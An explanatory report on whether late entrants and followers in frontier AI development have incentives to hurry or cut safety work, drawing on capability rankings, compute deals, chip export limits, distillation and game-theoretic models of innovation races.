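# Late entrants to frontier AI: incentives to speed up or cut back on safety

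## Late entrants, followers and what cutting corners means

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them or try to, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Some began years after their competitors, and some led for a while and then fell behind. Many researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and laws steer AI, worry that competition leads developers to release systems before anyone has tested them properly. One version of this worry is that companies that started late or fell behind may be tempted to cut safety work to free up time and money for catching up.

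That argument conflates entering late with being behind, and hurrying with neglecting safety, but these don't necessarily go together.

### Entry date and position

A late entrant is a company that began developing frontier-scale models after its main competitors, and it remains one whatever it does later. The leader is the company ahead in capability at a given time, and the follower is the company behind.

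Rankings at the frontier change quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place on the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

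The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower, measured in index points or in months, and the two units can give rather different impressions. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the gap in months by finding when a closed model first scored as high as a newly released model. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, the strongest closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how long ago a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score, so it doesn't show how long GLM-5.2's developer would need to gain the remaining nine points.

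Entry dates are ambiguous too. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a survey of business research, notes that being first can mean first with a technology, with a product or in a particular market. Mustafa Suleyman, who helped start the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, pointed out to the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI did not start until 2015. By founding date, OpenAI was a late entrant. Counting from the start of frontier-scale development removes some of the confusion, though companies do not always announce when they began it.

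### Three situations

A new company has no older business to protect and depends heavily on what investors expect of its next model. An established company that has fallen behind has customers and revenue, and its staff usually remember being ahead. A fast follower intends to stay slightly behind so that the leader pays for the expensive mistakes. Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, describes this strategy as especially attractive to agile firms with plenty of money.

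Microsoft has been in two of these situations within about a year. In April 2025, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*, Suleyman said that it was cheaper to build models three or six months after the frontier, and that the strategy was to play "a very tight second". This may have been partly presentation, since a company that cannot lead has some reason to say that it does not want to. By June 2026 Semafor was describing a company that had leapt ahead by funding OpenAI early, let its lead slip, and was now hurrying to build its own frontier models. Suleyman replied to sceptics that Microsoft had the resources to catch up. A company that used to lead might be alarmed by a gap that would call for no emergency measures if the company had chosen it.

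Anthropic shows why a developer's entry date and its position should be recorded separately. In its announcement of a later funding round, the company dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, but its team already had experience in the field. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, it listed the team's earlier work, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

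Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. This suggests that Claude had been ahead of what the public could use. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

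Anthropic is therefore a late entrant and, on that measure, the leader. It also scores best on the main published index of AI companies' safety practices. Whether a researcher counts that score in favour of late entrants or leaders depends on whether they sort companies by entry date or current position.

### Speeding up and cutting corners

People who warn about companies in second place usually claim both that followers speed up and that they cut corners, meaning that they skip, shorten or underfund safety work they would have done without competitive pressure. Safety work here means roughly what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls responsible development. It includes testing systems for safety and security, assessing their social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails.

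The two claims are easy to conflate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, describes pressure to prioritize development speed over careful testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would shorten the time available for safety research and draw resources away from it. Some mathematical models combine the claims by assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who act safely incur a cost and advance at speed 1. Players who ignore safety advance at a speed above 1, and there is no other way to go faster.

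Real companies do. They can buy more computing power, hire more people or find a better training method. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for this by giving each company two separate spending decisions, one on performance and one on safety:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the company's system and s is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster. X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power it devotes to performance and safety, A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β set how steeply the returns rise. A follower in this model can speed up without cutting anything by doubling X_p and leaving X_s unchanged.

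Its system may still be more dangerous than before, because of the last factor. When θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. If α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, doubling spending on performance while holding safety spending constant lowers the odds of a safe outcome by about 29 per cent, and the company must also double its safety spending to keep the odds unchanged. If θ = 2, the system becomes less safe even if the company doubles both. A company can therefore add to the risk by moving faster, even if it keeps every test it planned.

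Goldman (2025), in Fortune, quotes Suleyman as saying that developers should go as fast as possible within the constraints of avoiding harm. This is an executive's statement of his intentions, and it shows only that the position is coherent. Suleyman also told Semafor that he refuses to let Microsoft use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), which is one of the quicker ways for a follower to catch up.

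A developer can also cut corners without speeding up. A follower that is losing money to its competitors might shrink its safety team to save on salaries and still release its next model on the date originally planned. A fast follower might skip some tests because the leader has already run them on a similar system.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to skip one safety step. Skipping raises its chance of winning, and it also raises the probability of an accident. A company that cares only about its own returns gains from skipping if

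(added chance of winning × prize) > (added accident probability × loss the company itself bears)

The prize is the profit, market share or strategic power the company gets by being first or ahead. Suppose it is worth 100, and skipping safety work adds 5 percentage points to the company's chance of winning and 2 points to the probability of an accident. The accident would do 500 of damage, of which the company would bear 100. The company's expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and its expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so it comes out ahead by skipping the work. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 0.02 × 500 = 10, twice the company's expected gain.

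The other 400 is shared harm, meaning damage from an unsafe system that falls on competitors and the public. The company does not count it in its own calculation. If the company had to bear more than 250 of the 500, the private cost would exceed 5 and the same step would be worth keeping. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues suggest that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made the firm bear more of the loss.

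They also treat a company that cares only about profit as a worst case and warn against taking it literally, since the people who run and work for AI companies care what their products do to others. They add that assuming companies are driven by profit can help make that true.

### Equilibrium

A second company faces the same choice. Their choices are in equilibrium if neither company would gain by changing only its own. To find an equilibrium here, suppose two equal companies each win half the time when they make the same choice, and a company that skips the step while the other doesn't wins 55 per cent of the time. Each skipped step adds 2 percentage points to the probability of an accident. An accident causes 500 in damage, of which 100 falls on each company and 300 on the public, whichever company caused it.

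| Company's choice | Competitor's choice | Company's expected value | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the step | Keep the step | 50 | 0 |
| Skip it | Keep the step | 53 | 6 |
| Keep the step | Skip it | 43 | 6 |
| Skip it | Skip it | 46 | 12 |

Whatever the competitor does, skipping the step is worth 3 more than keeping it. Both companies therefore skip, and each ends up with 46 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had kept the step. Each still has a one-half chance of winning, so neither gains anything from the extra risk. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. One remedy they discuss is trust, meaning each company's confidence that the other will act safely. Trust alone would not change the outcome in this table, because skipping is worth 3 more either way. Changing the payoffs would help, and repetition might too, since companies that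 face each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence.

Neither company in the table is late or behind, so competition alone is enough to produce the bad outcome, at least with these numbers. Lateness matters only if it changes the numbers for one company more than for the other.

### What lateness does to the numbers

How much cutting corners improves a company's chance of winning depends on how far it is from its competitors. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make corner-cutting worse, because a little extra speed can then decide who is first. A company far behind gains less. If it is four months behind, skipping a two-week test closes little more than a tenth of the gap.

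A first-mover advantage is the benefit of arriving earlier, as opposed to having a better product. Montgomery and Lieberman, in *First Movers Advantages*, trace it partly to acquiring scarce resources before competitors do and partly to the cost to customers of switching. A late entrant has already missed some of this benefit. It also has advantages of its own, such as free-riding on the pioneer's investments and waiting until the technology and the market are less uncertain, which make speed less valuable. But a new company that needs one impressive model to raise its next round of funding may value a brief lead more than a rich competitor would. The rapid turnover at the top makes each stint as leader worth less, but it also puts the lead within a follower's reach.

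It is harder to say whether cutting corners adds more or less accident risk when a follower does it. A follower can study the leader's failures, so it may learn less from a given test and add less risk by skipping it. But an inexperienced follower may need the test more. The added risk also depends heavily on which companies can cause a disaster. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, any company can cause one, whoever wins. In an alternative version, only the winner's system is dangerous, so a company with little chance of winning adds little risk by being careless.

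A new company can lose no more than it owns, while Microsoft would risk Windows, Office and its cloud business as well as its models.

The simple inequality also ignores the loss of the prize in a disaster, which Jensen and colleagues include. Suppose there was no accident risk before the step was dropped. A follower that raises its chance of winning from 30 to 35 per cent by skipping the step then nets 2.3, compared with 3 in the simple version. A leader going from 70 to 75 per cent nets only 1.5, because a disaster would wipe out a larger expected prize. The follower therefore has somewhat more reason to gamble, provided that skipping the step raises both companies' chances by the same 5 points.

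### What the evidence can show about incentives

We can use theory to work out which way an incentive points once we have values for the prize, the gap between competitors and the cost of safety, but not to find those values for OpenAI or Microsoft.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the option labelled Unsafe. The researchers designed that option to offer speed and a way to catch up, so the finding shows how people act when taking a risk makes them faster. A laboratory game cannot show how much speed an AI company gains by dropping a test, because that depends on how AI development works.

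Comparing companies shows how their practices differ, but there are few frontier developers, and their differences in size, country and management make it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead or behind. Company histories also show when practices changed. If a company shortened its testing just after losing the lead, and its staff or documents cite the competitor as the reason, that is better evidence of an incentive than a low average grade. Policies and laws show written incentives, such as a clause that relaxes a company's safeguards when a competitor releases something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it.

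A poor safety record alone is weak evidence that being behind gives a company an incentive to cut back on safety. Jensen and colleagues show that a company that believes safety is cheap to achieve will see less need to spend on it, wherever it stands in the race. Askell and colleagues add that companies may let standards slip unintentionally because they fail to foresee the effects of low investment in safety. Catching up would not fix either problem. A good record doesn't prove that the incentive is absent, either, since founders or staff may be resisting it at some sacrifice.

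Whether a company is cutting corners, as defined above, depends on what it would have done without competitive pressure, which nobody can observe. The closest substitutes are comparisons of the same company before and after it lost its lead, and of similar companies in different competitive positions.

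## How late entrants differ in capability, computing power and strategy

Comparing companies in different competitive positions only helps if we know how else they differ. Some late entrants own more computing power than most of their competitors, while others face limits on which chips they may buy. Some rely on advertising or satellite revenue, and others depend on their next funding round. These differences affect how much a late entrant gains by hurrying and what it gives up by testing its models properly.

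### Eleven developers

The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026. According to its methodology, version 5.0 of the index combines nine tests, mostly of English text, and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The entry dates are approximate. For companies that began as AI developers, the table uses the founding year, and for established companies, the year of the first model in the current family or its predecessor. The computing column lists large rental deals and sites that Epoch AI ranks among the world's largest.

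| Developer | Began | Recent model | Score | Large computing sites and rentals | Weights | Main funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW; also rents from SpaceX | Closed | Investors, sales |
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60–65 | Stargate Abilene, 824 MW | Mostly closed | Investors, sales |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Rents some from SpaceX | Mostly closed | Advertising, cloud |
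| Meta | 2023 (Llama) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | Hyperion, 1,632 MW planned | Both | Advertising |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – | Both | Investors |
| Alibaba | 2023 (Qwen) | Qwen4 Max | 43 | – | Both | Online retail, cloud |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4.7 | 35 | Colossus 2, 946 MW | Mostly closed | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | – | Open | The hedge fund High-Flyer |
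| Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-5.3 | 32 | – | Open | Investors |
| Xiaomi | 2025 (MiMo) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | – | Open | Phones, cars |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | – | Both | Investors |

OpenAI's score is a range because GPT-6.2 Astra ranked below Claude Fable 5.2 and above Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta's score of 50 slightly overstates its position because it belongs to Muse Wonder Full, for which Artificial Analysis lists no price. The version of Muse Wonder with a listed price scored 44.

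The two oldest of these developers both score near the top, so an early start may well help, but among the later ones entry year is only weakly related to position. Six developers have a start date of 2023, and their scores range from 26 to 50. Xiaomi started two years after Mistral and scores higher, while Z.ai is older than Anthropic and has about half its score. The start dates are also debatable, since Meta would not be a late entrant if dated from 2013, when it opened its AI research laboratory.

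Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that a change in score between versions may come from the tests as much as from the models. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 in the comparison described earlier but 34 on a later version of the index.

The gaps between models also depend on the test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has models produce documents and other work from 44 occupations, and judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model made them. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with a rating of 1866, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 were practically level with it, given margins of error of about 25 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1746, was level with Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1733, although they are 27 points apart on the main index.

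One possible reason is that developers can prepare for this test because its tasks are public, while the most heavily weighted knowledge-work test in the main index is private. Another is that followers have caught up on ordinary office work but remain behind on difficult science and coding. Either way, a company selling to offices faces a smaller capability gap than the index shows, and has less reason to worry about it.

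### A late entrant with more chips than it used

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a follower with plenty of computing power. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In September, Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 site first in the world. The November update, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), puts it second at about 946 megawatts (MW), behind the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

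These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. The order of the top sites could easily be wrong, but it is much more certain that xAI owns one of the largest in the world. Its model, Grok 4.7, scores 30 points below the leader.

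Part of the explanation is that xAI's competitors use its chips. Anthropic has rented about 325,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 since May for $1.25 billion a month, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, which draws on SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic had announced that it was taking all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 processors, so roughly 100,000 of the rented processors would be at Colossus 2.

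The two companies later enlarged the deal. Payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and $120.5 billion in total through 2029, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Google reportedly pays SpaceX another $920 million a month. It is unclear how much of Colossus 2 these deals leave for Grok, since the higher payments could reflect higher prices as well as more chips.

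SpaceX described the original contract as a way to earn money from unused capacity. If so, something other than a shortage of chips was holding Grok back in the spring of 2026, perhaps training methods, data, staff or a lack of customers. The older processors at Colossus 1 may also have been less useful for training the next model than for serving another company's users.

xAI does not seem to have given up. Musk wrote of the original lease that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's", as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, report. Under the amended contracts either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and in November Musk predicted that it would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*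 (2026) notes that he offered no independent test results for this.

The rental price also allows a rough estimate of what computing power for safety tests costs. At $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 processors, each processor costs about $3,850 a month. A test that used 1,000 of them for a week would cost SpaceX about $0.9 million in lost rent, less than 0.01% of the $16.4 billion its AI division invested in the third quarter. If xAI skipped such a test, it would mostly save time and staff.

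Renting computing power to a competitor also changes what a late entrant stands to gain from winning. Anthropic accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $5 billion. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than a laboratory's. SpaceX presumably still wants Grok to win, but it loses less than an ordinary competitor does when Anthropic stays ahead.

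### Chinese developers and the chip limits

Chinese developers, by contrast, have limited access to the most advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The original rules covered chips with both high processing speed and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version with slower links, until the October 2023 revision covered that chip too.

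Slow links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to exchange results at every step, and they sit idle while they wait. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips calculated and communicated at the same time. The model also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, which reduces the calculation needed.

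Some of the low training costs that Chinese companies became known for are unverified or incomplete. Willison (2025) quotes a CNBC report in which an unnamed source said Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. CNBC could not verify the figure. DeepSeek's own figure for V3, about $5.6 million, leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Because of such work, a company needs many more chips than its final training run uses.

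The three largest operating sites that Epoch AI names, and the five largest planned ones, are all in the United States. Its coverage is incomplete, and Chinese companies may have capacity that outsiders have not found. But the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba score 46 and 43, well above xAI, which has an enormous data centre, so computing power alone evidently does not determine a company's position.

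The supply of chips may affect how a company treats safety, because safety tests need chips too. When xAI had idle chips, it could have run more safety tests without delaying training. A company that cannot buy enough chips would have to take them away from training or paying customers to run the same tests.

### How followers catch up

A follower can start from what others have published. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and DeepSeek later published a detailed account of how it trained V3. From such papers a follower can learn which approaches work and, sometimes more usefully, which ones it need not try. Published work helps less with the newest models, because the leading companies now publish much less about how they train them.

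Hiring fills some of that gap. Experienced researchers know how to clean data, how to tell when a training run is about to fail, and many other things that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Mistral's came from Google DeepMind and Meta. A late entrant inside a larger company can also bring in staff from other parts of the business. Musk credited Starlink engineers with helping to rewrite the software that trains and runs Grok. xAI has also used a partner. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the company's first model trained with Cursor, a programming assistant. SpaceX later bought Cursor.

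Distillation copies behaviour directly. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest. In the simplest version it adjusts its model's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log q_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th word or word fragment of the stronger model's answer, and q_θ is the probability that the follower's model assigns to that fragment given the question and the answer so far. The sum is small when the follower's model assigns high probability to the stronger model's answers. The follower needs access only to the stronger model's outputs, not to its parameters or training data. But it can learn only what the answers to its questions reveal, and a company that only imitates the leader's answers has no obvious way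 to get ahead.

A late entrant can skip most of the early training by building on an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis lists, for example, Multiverse Computing's Quasar 438B, which builds on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Nex AGI's Nex-N2-Pro, which builds on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But this starting point is well below the frontier. In early November, the best open model scored 33 and the best closed one scored 60.

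Finally, reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time as chips and training methods improve. Suppose the cost halves every h months. A follower that arrives L months after the leader then pays

C_follower = C_leader × 2^(−L/h)

If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months, a follower four months behind pays 71 per cent of what the leader paid, and one a year behind pays 35 per cent. Waiting a few months saves fairly little on its own. Suleyman's claim that it is cheaper to build three to six months behind the frontier makes more sense if the follower also saves on research by copying.

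None of these routes gives a follower the leader's safety testing along with the capability. A follower can learn what to look for from the leader's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's risks and tests at release. It still has to test its own model, because training on different data can produce different faults. If copying shortens development but not testing, testing takes up a larger share of the schedule and becomes a more tempting place to save time.

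### Measured lags

Most published estimates of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. The four-month average mentioned earlier comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), in Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The two estimates agree fairly well given how different the tests are, but two models are a small sample, and other skills may spread faster or slower than hacking.

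These figures measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, although people often read them as the gap between Chinese and American companies, or between late entrants and early ones. In early November, Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the highest-ranked open model, with a score of 33, when Kimi K3.1 Pro already had 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest model from Moonshot, a Chinese late entrant known for open models, but it evidently did not count as open. An estimate of the open-weight lag leaves such a model out and so makes Chinese developers look further behind than they are. It also makes xAI look further ahead than it is, because Grok 4.7 is closed but scores only two points more than the best open model.

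Release dates also don't show which models companies have in-house. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for safety research, and a developer may keep a model for months before anyone outside can test it. If leaders hold models back longer than followers do, the capability gap is wider than release dates suggest, and a follower that hurries its release looks closer to the frontier than it is.

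### What a lead is worth

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of first-mover advantage in AI, beginning with user data. Users supply questions, corrections and preferences that the developer uses to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Rare questions are especially valuable because a developer can hardly invent them in advance.

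Using an AI system also creates switching costs. An AI agent that has learned someone's habits and can access their files is troublesome to replace, even with a slightly better one. Choi and colleagues expect these costs to rise as people build AI systems into their daily work.

They take a third source of advantage, an intelligence feedback loop, from Korinek and Vipra (2025). An AI company's staff use its best internal model to write code and do research, so the company with the best model makes faster progress on the next one. In principle, this could let a leader keep widening its lead. If that happened, a follower four months behind would fall further behind each month, and would have a strong reason to act before the gap became permanent.

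So far no company has pulled away from the others in this way, and the leader still changes often. The loop might instead be helping several companies at once, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all score at least 60 while no other company scores above 50. But one month's scores don't show whether that gap is growing, and the gap may have a simpler explanation, such as money. Anthropic can pay SpaceX billions of dollars a month because customers buy its models.

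A company has to weigh all this against what it saves by letting others go first. Suppose building a model first costs 100 and copying it later costs 50. The leader then has to earn 50 more than it would have earned as a follower. That is 12.5 a month if it keeps first place for four months, or about 31 a month if it keeps it for about seven weeks, the recent median. If some customers stay after the lead is gone and are worth 30 to the company, the seven-week figure drops to about 12.5 a month. A short lead can therefore be worth paying for if switching is difficult, but if switching is easy, the extra spending mostly helps competitors learn.

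### What followers sell

A follower with a weaker model needs another reason for customers to choose it, and the obvious one is a low price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* reports that, on an older version of the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.96 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 at its cheapest setting. Claude scored up to 53 and GLM-5.2 scored 34, but many customers don't need the extra capability.

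Leaders can cut prices too. In early November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at its medium setting matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 46 at $0.36 a task, compared with $3.68 for Kimi. At its low setting, it matched Grok 4.7's score of 35 at $0.16 a task, compared with at least $6.18 for Grok. The cost per task depends on both the price per word and how much text the model generates, so a model with a low list price can still be expensive to use. At least on these tasks, several followers performed worse and cost more, which leaves them little room to compete on price.

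Releasing open weights is another way to win users. Other companies can run and adapt the model on their own chips, so open release is especially attractive to a developer that is short of chips. The developer gives up some sales and nearly all control over the model. Choi and colleagues assume in their model that a company can withdraw a system once it proves unsafe, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Skipping a test before an open release is therefore riskier than skipping the same test on a closed model.

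Some followers may offer fewer restrictions on use. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but requires verification for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it offers for specialised cyber and biomedical work. A less strict company could win customers whom a leader turns away. It could do this without releasing anything sooner, because the weaker safeguards are themselves the selling point. Even xAI, however, forbids impersonation and mass calling in its terms for Grok Bot, an agent that can telephone businesses for its users, as Teslarati's *Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* reports.

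Established companies can put a model into products that people already have. xAI includes Grok Bot in paid subscriptions to the social network X, and it has been in Tesla cars since September. Daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 in late October. On 1 November Musk wrote that serving them cost too much relative to revenue, and users found that their weekly limits had shrunk. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) points out that SpaceX could rent the same processors to other laboratories at higher rates. xAI gained users quickly through these existing products, but serving them used chips that Anthropic would have paid more for.

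One strategy is to outspend every competitor. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, with $600 to $700 billion projected for 2026, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX's AI division invested more than twice its revenue in the third quarter. Such spending can add pressure to move fast, because hardware quickly loses its advantage. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A follower that has just bought a record-sized data centre therefore has good reason to train and release a model before data centres of that size become ordinary, though renting part of it to a competitor relieves some of that pressure.

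## Theory of innovation races: when followers speed up, give up or gamble

Economists studied followers in innovation races for decades before anyone included the risk of disaster in a model of AI development. Most of their models describe firms racing for a patent, where a firm whose gamble fails loses time and money but harms nobody else. In some of these models the follower works harder, and in others it quits or tries a risky approach that is unlikely to succeed. Much depends on whether a follower can overtake the leader and whether second place earns anything. AI companies differ from firms in patent races on both points.

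### When a small lead ends the race

Imagine two firms that want the same patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery in the next month rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. If the patent is worth V, a month of research costs c, and a firm with experience ω has a chance μ(ω) of making the discovery that month, its expected profit for the month is

μ(ω) · V − c

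*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's expected net return from research is negative at first, when the firm knows little, and positive later. One firm alone would make money overall, but two firms would both lose money if they both carried on until the discovery. If one firm starts earlier, the other drops out immediately, however short its delay.

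If both firms did research, the one with the head start would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing profitable even against a competitor. From then on it would never quit. The follower would not yet have reached that level, so it would expect a loss and leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the leader has no reason to give up early and the follower has no reason to spend anything.

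The follower leaves the race even though it might have made the discovery first. Its chance could be nearly as good as the leader's, but it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues also rule out threats that a firm would not carry out. Otherwise the follower could announce that it would never quit, and the leader would leave instead.

In this model, entering late and being behind are the same thing, because both firms gain experience at the same fixed rate. The model therefore doesn't cover a late entrant that can buy more computing power or hire better researchers. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets players differ in more ways. Who wins also depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor, and competition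 affects its behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

### How leapfrogging keeps a follower in

A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the race into stages, where a firm needs a preliminary invention before it can develop the patentable product. A follower with less experience may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first. It then becomes the leader, and the old leader may drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may quit at the start, stay for a limited time or keep going until someone wins.

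A follower can also overtake if the leader doesn't learn of its progress in time. In another of their models, firms learn about each other's progress one period late. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step or pay more than twice as much to take two. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of getting it.

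If the leader takes one step, the follower can spend 30 to draw level and get an even chance of winning 100, for an expected profit of 20. If the leader takes two steps, a follower that tries to catch up loses the 30. Either firm could exploit a predictable rival, so in equilibrium the leader takes two steps 40 per cent of the time and the follower tries to catch up 40 per cent of the time. The follower wins in 12 per cent of cases, and its expected profit is zero.

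A follower that needs three steps drops out because it cannot draw level in time. If instead the firms are level with one step left each, both pay for two steps and each can expect a profit of 20. Each could expect 40 if both took the cheap single step.

How far behind a follower can be and still compete depends on the information lag. Halving the lag halves that distance, and as the lag approaches zero, the follower quits however small the gap. A larger prize doesn't change what a follower two steps behind does, but it lengthens the part of the race in which a follower one step behind still competes.

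AI companies can see each other's released models but not the ones they keep in-house. The 1983 model implies that this secrecy gives followers some reason to keep competing. Secrecy also helps a firm that is pulling away. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add the danger of a shared disaster to this kind of race and find that a longer lag before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its competitor can respond.

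### Effort rises as the gap closes

In the models so far, the follower mostly chooses between staying in the race and leaving it. When firms can also choose how hard to work, the follower usually does less than the leader. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also by Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro find much the same pattern in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), which models a two-stage patent race where both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

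In these models, firms hurry when they are close to their rivals, and being behind discourages them. This is nearly the reverse of the worry that followers hurry because they are behind. A follower that catches up also makes the leader hurry.

Many older models assume that past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery, as if the firm bought a new lottery ticket each month. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) instead lets firms keep what they have learned and finds that, under some conditions, the firm behind works to catch up. One possible reason is that a leader with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, while a follower still has to build its own.

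Patent races stop when someone wins, but many industries have no finishing line. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, model industries in which a follower must first match the leading technology before it can compete for the lead. What a firm gains from its next innovation then depends on how profitable each position is. These invented figures show how fiercer competition can change that:

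| | Leader's profit | Profit of each firm when level | Follower's profit | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild competition | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Fierce competition | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

When competition is fierce, firms that are level earn little profit, so they try hard to get ahead. A follower therefore gains very little at first by catching up. It may still try if it is patient, because most of the reward comes later, from the chance to pull ahead.

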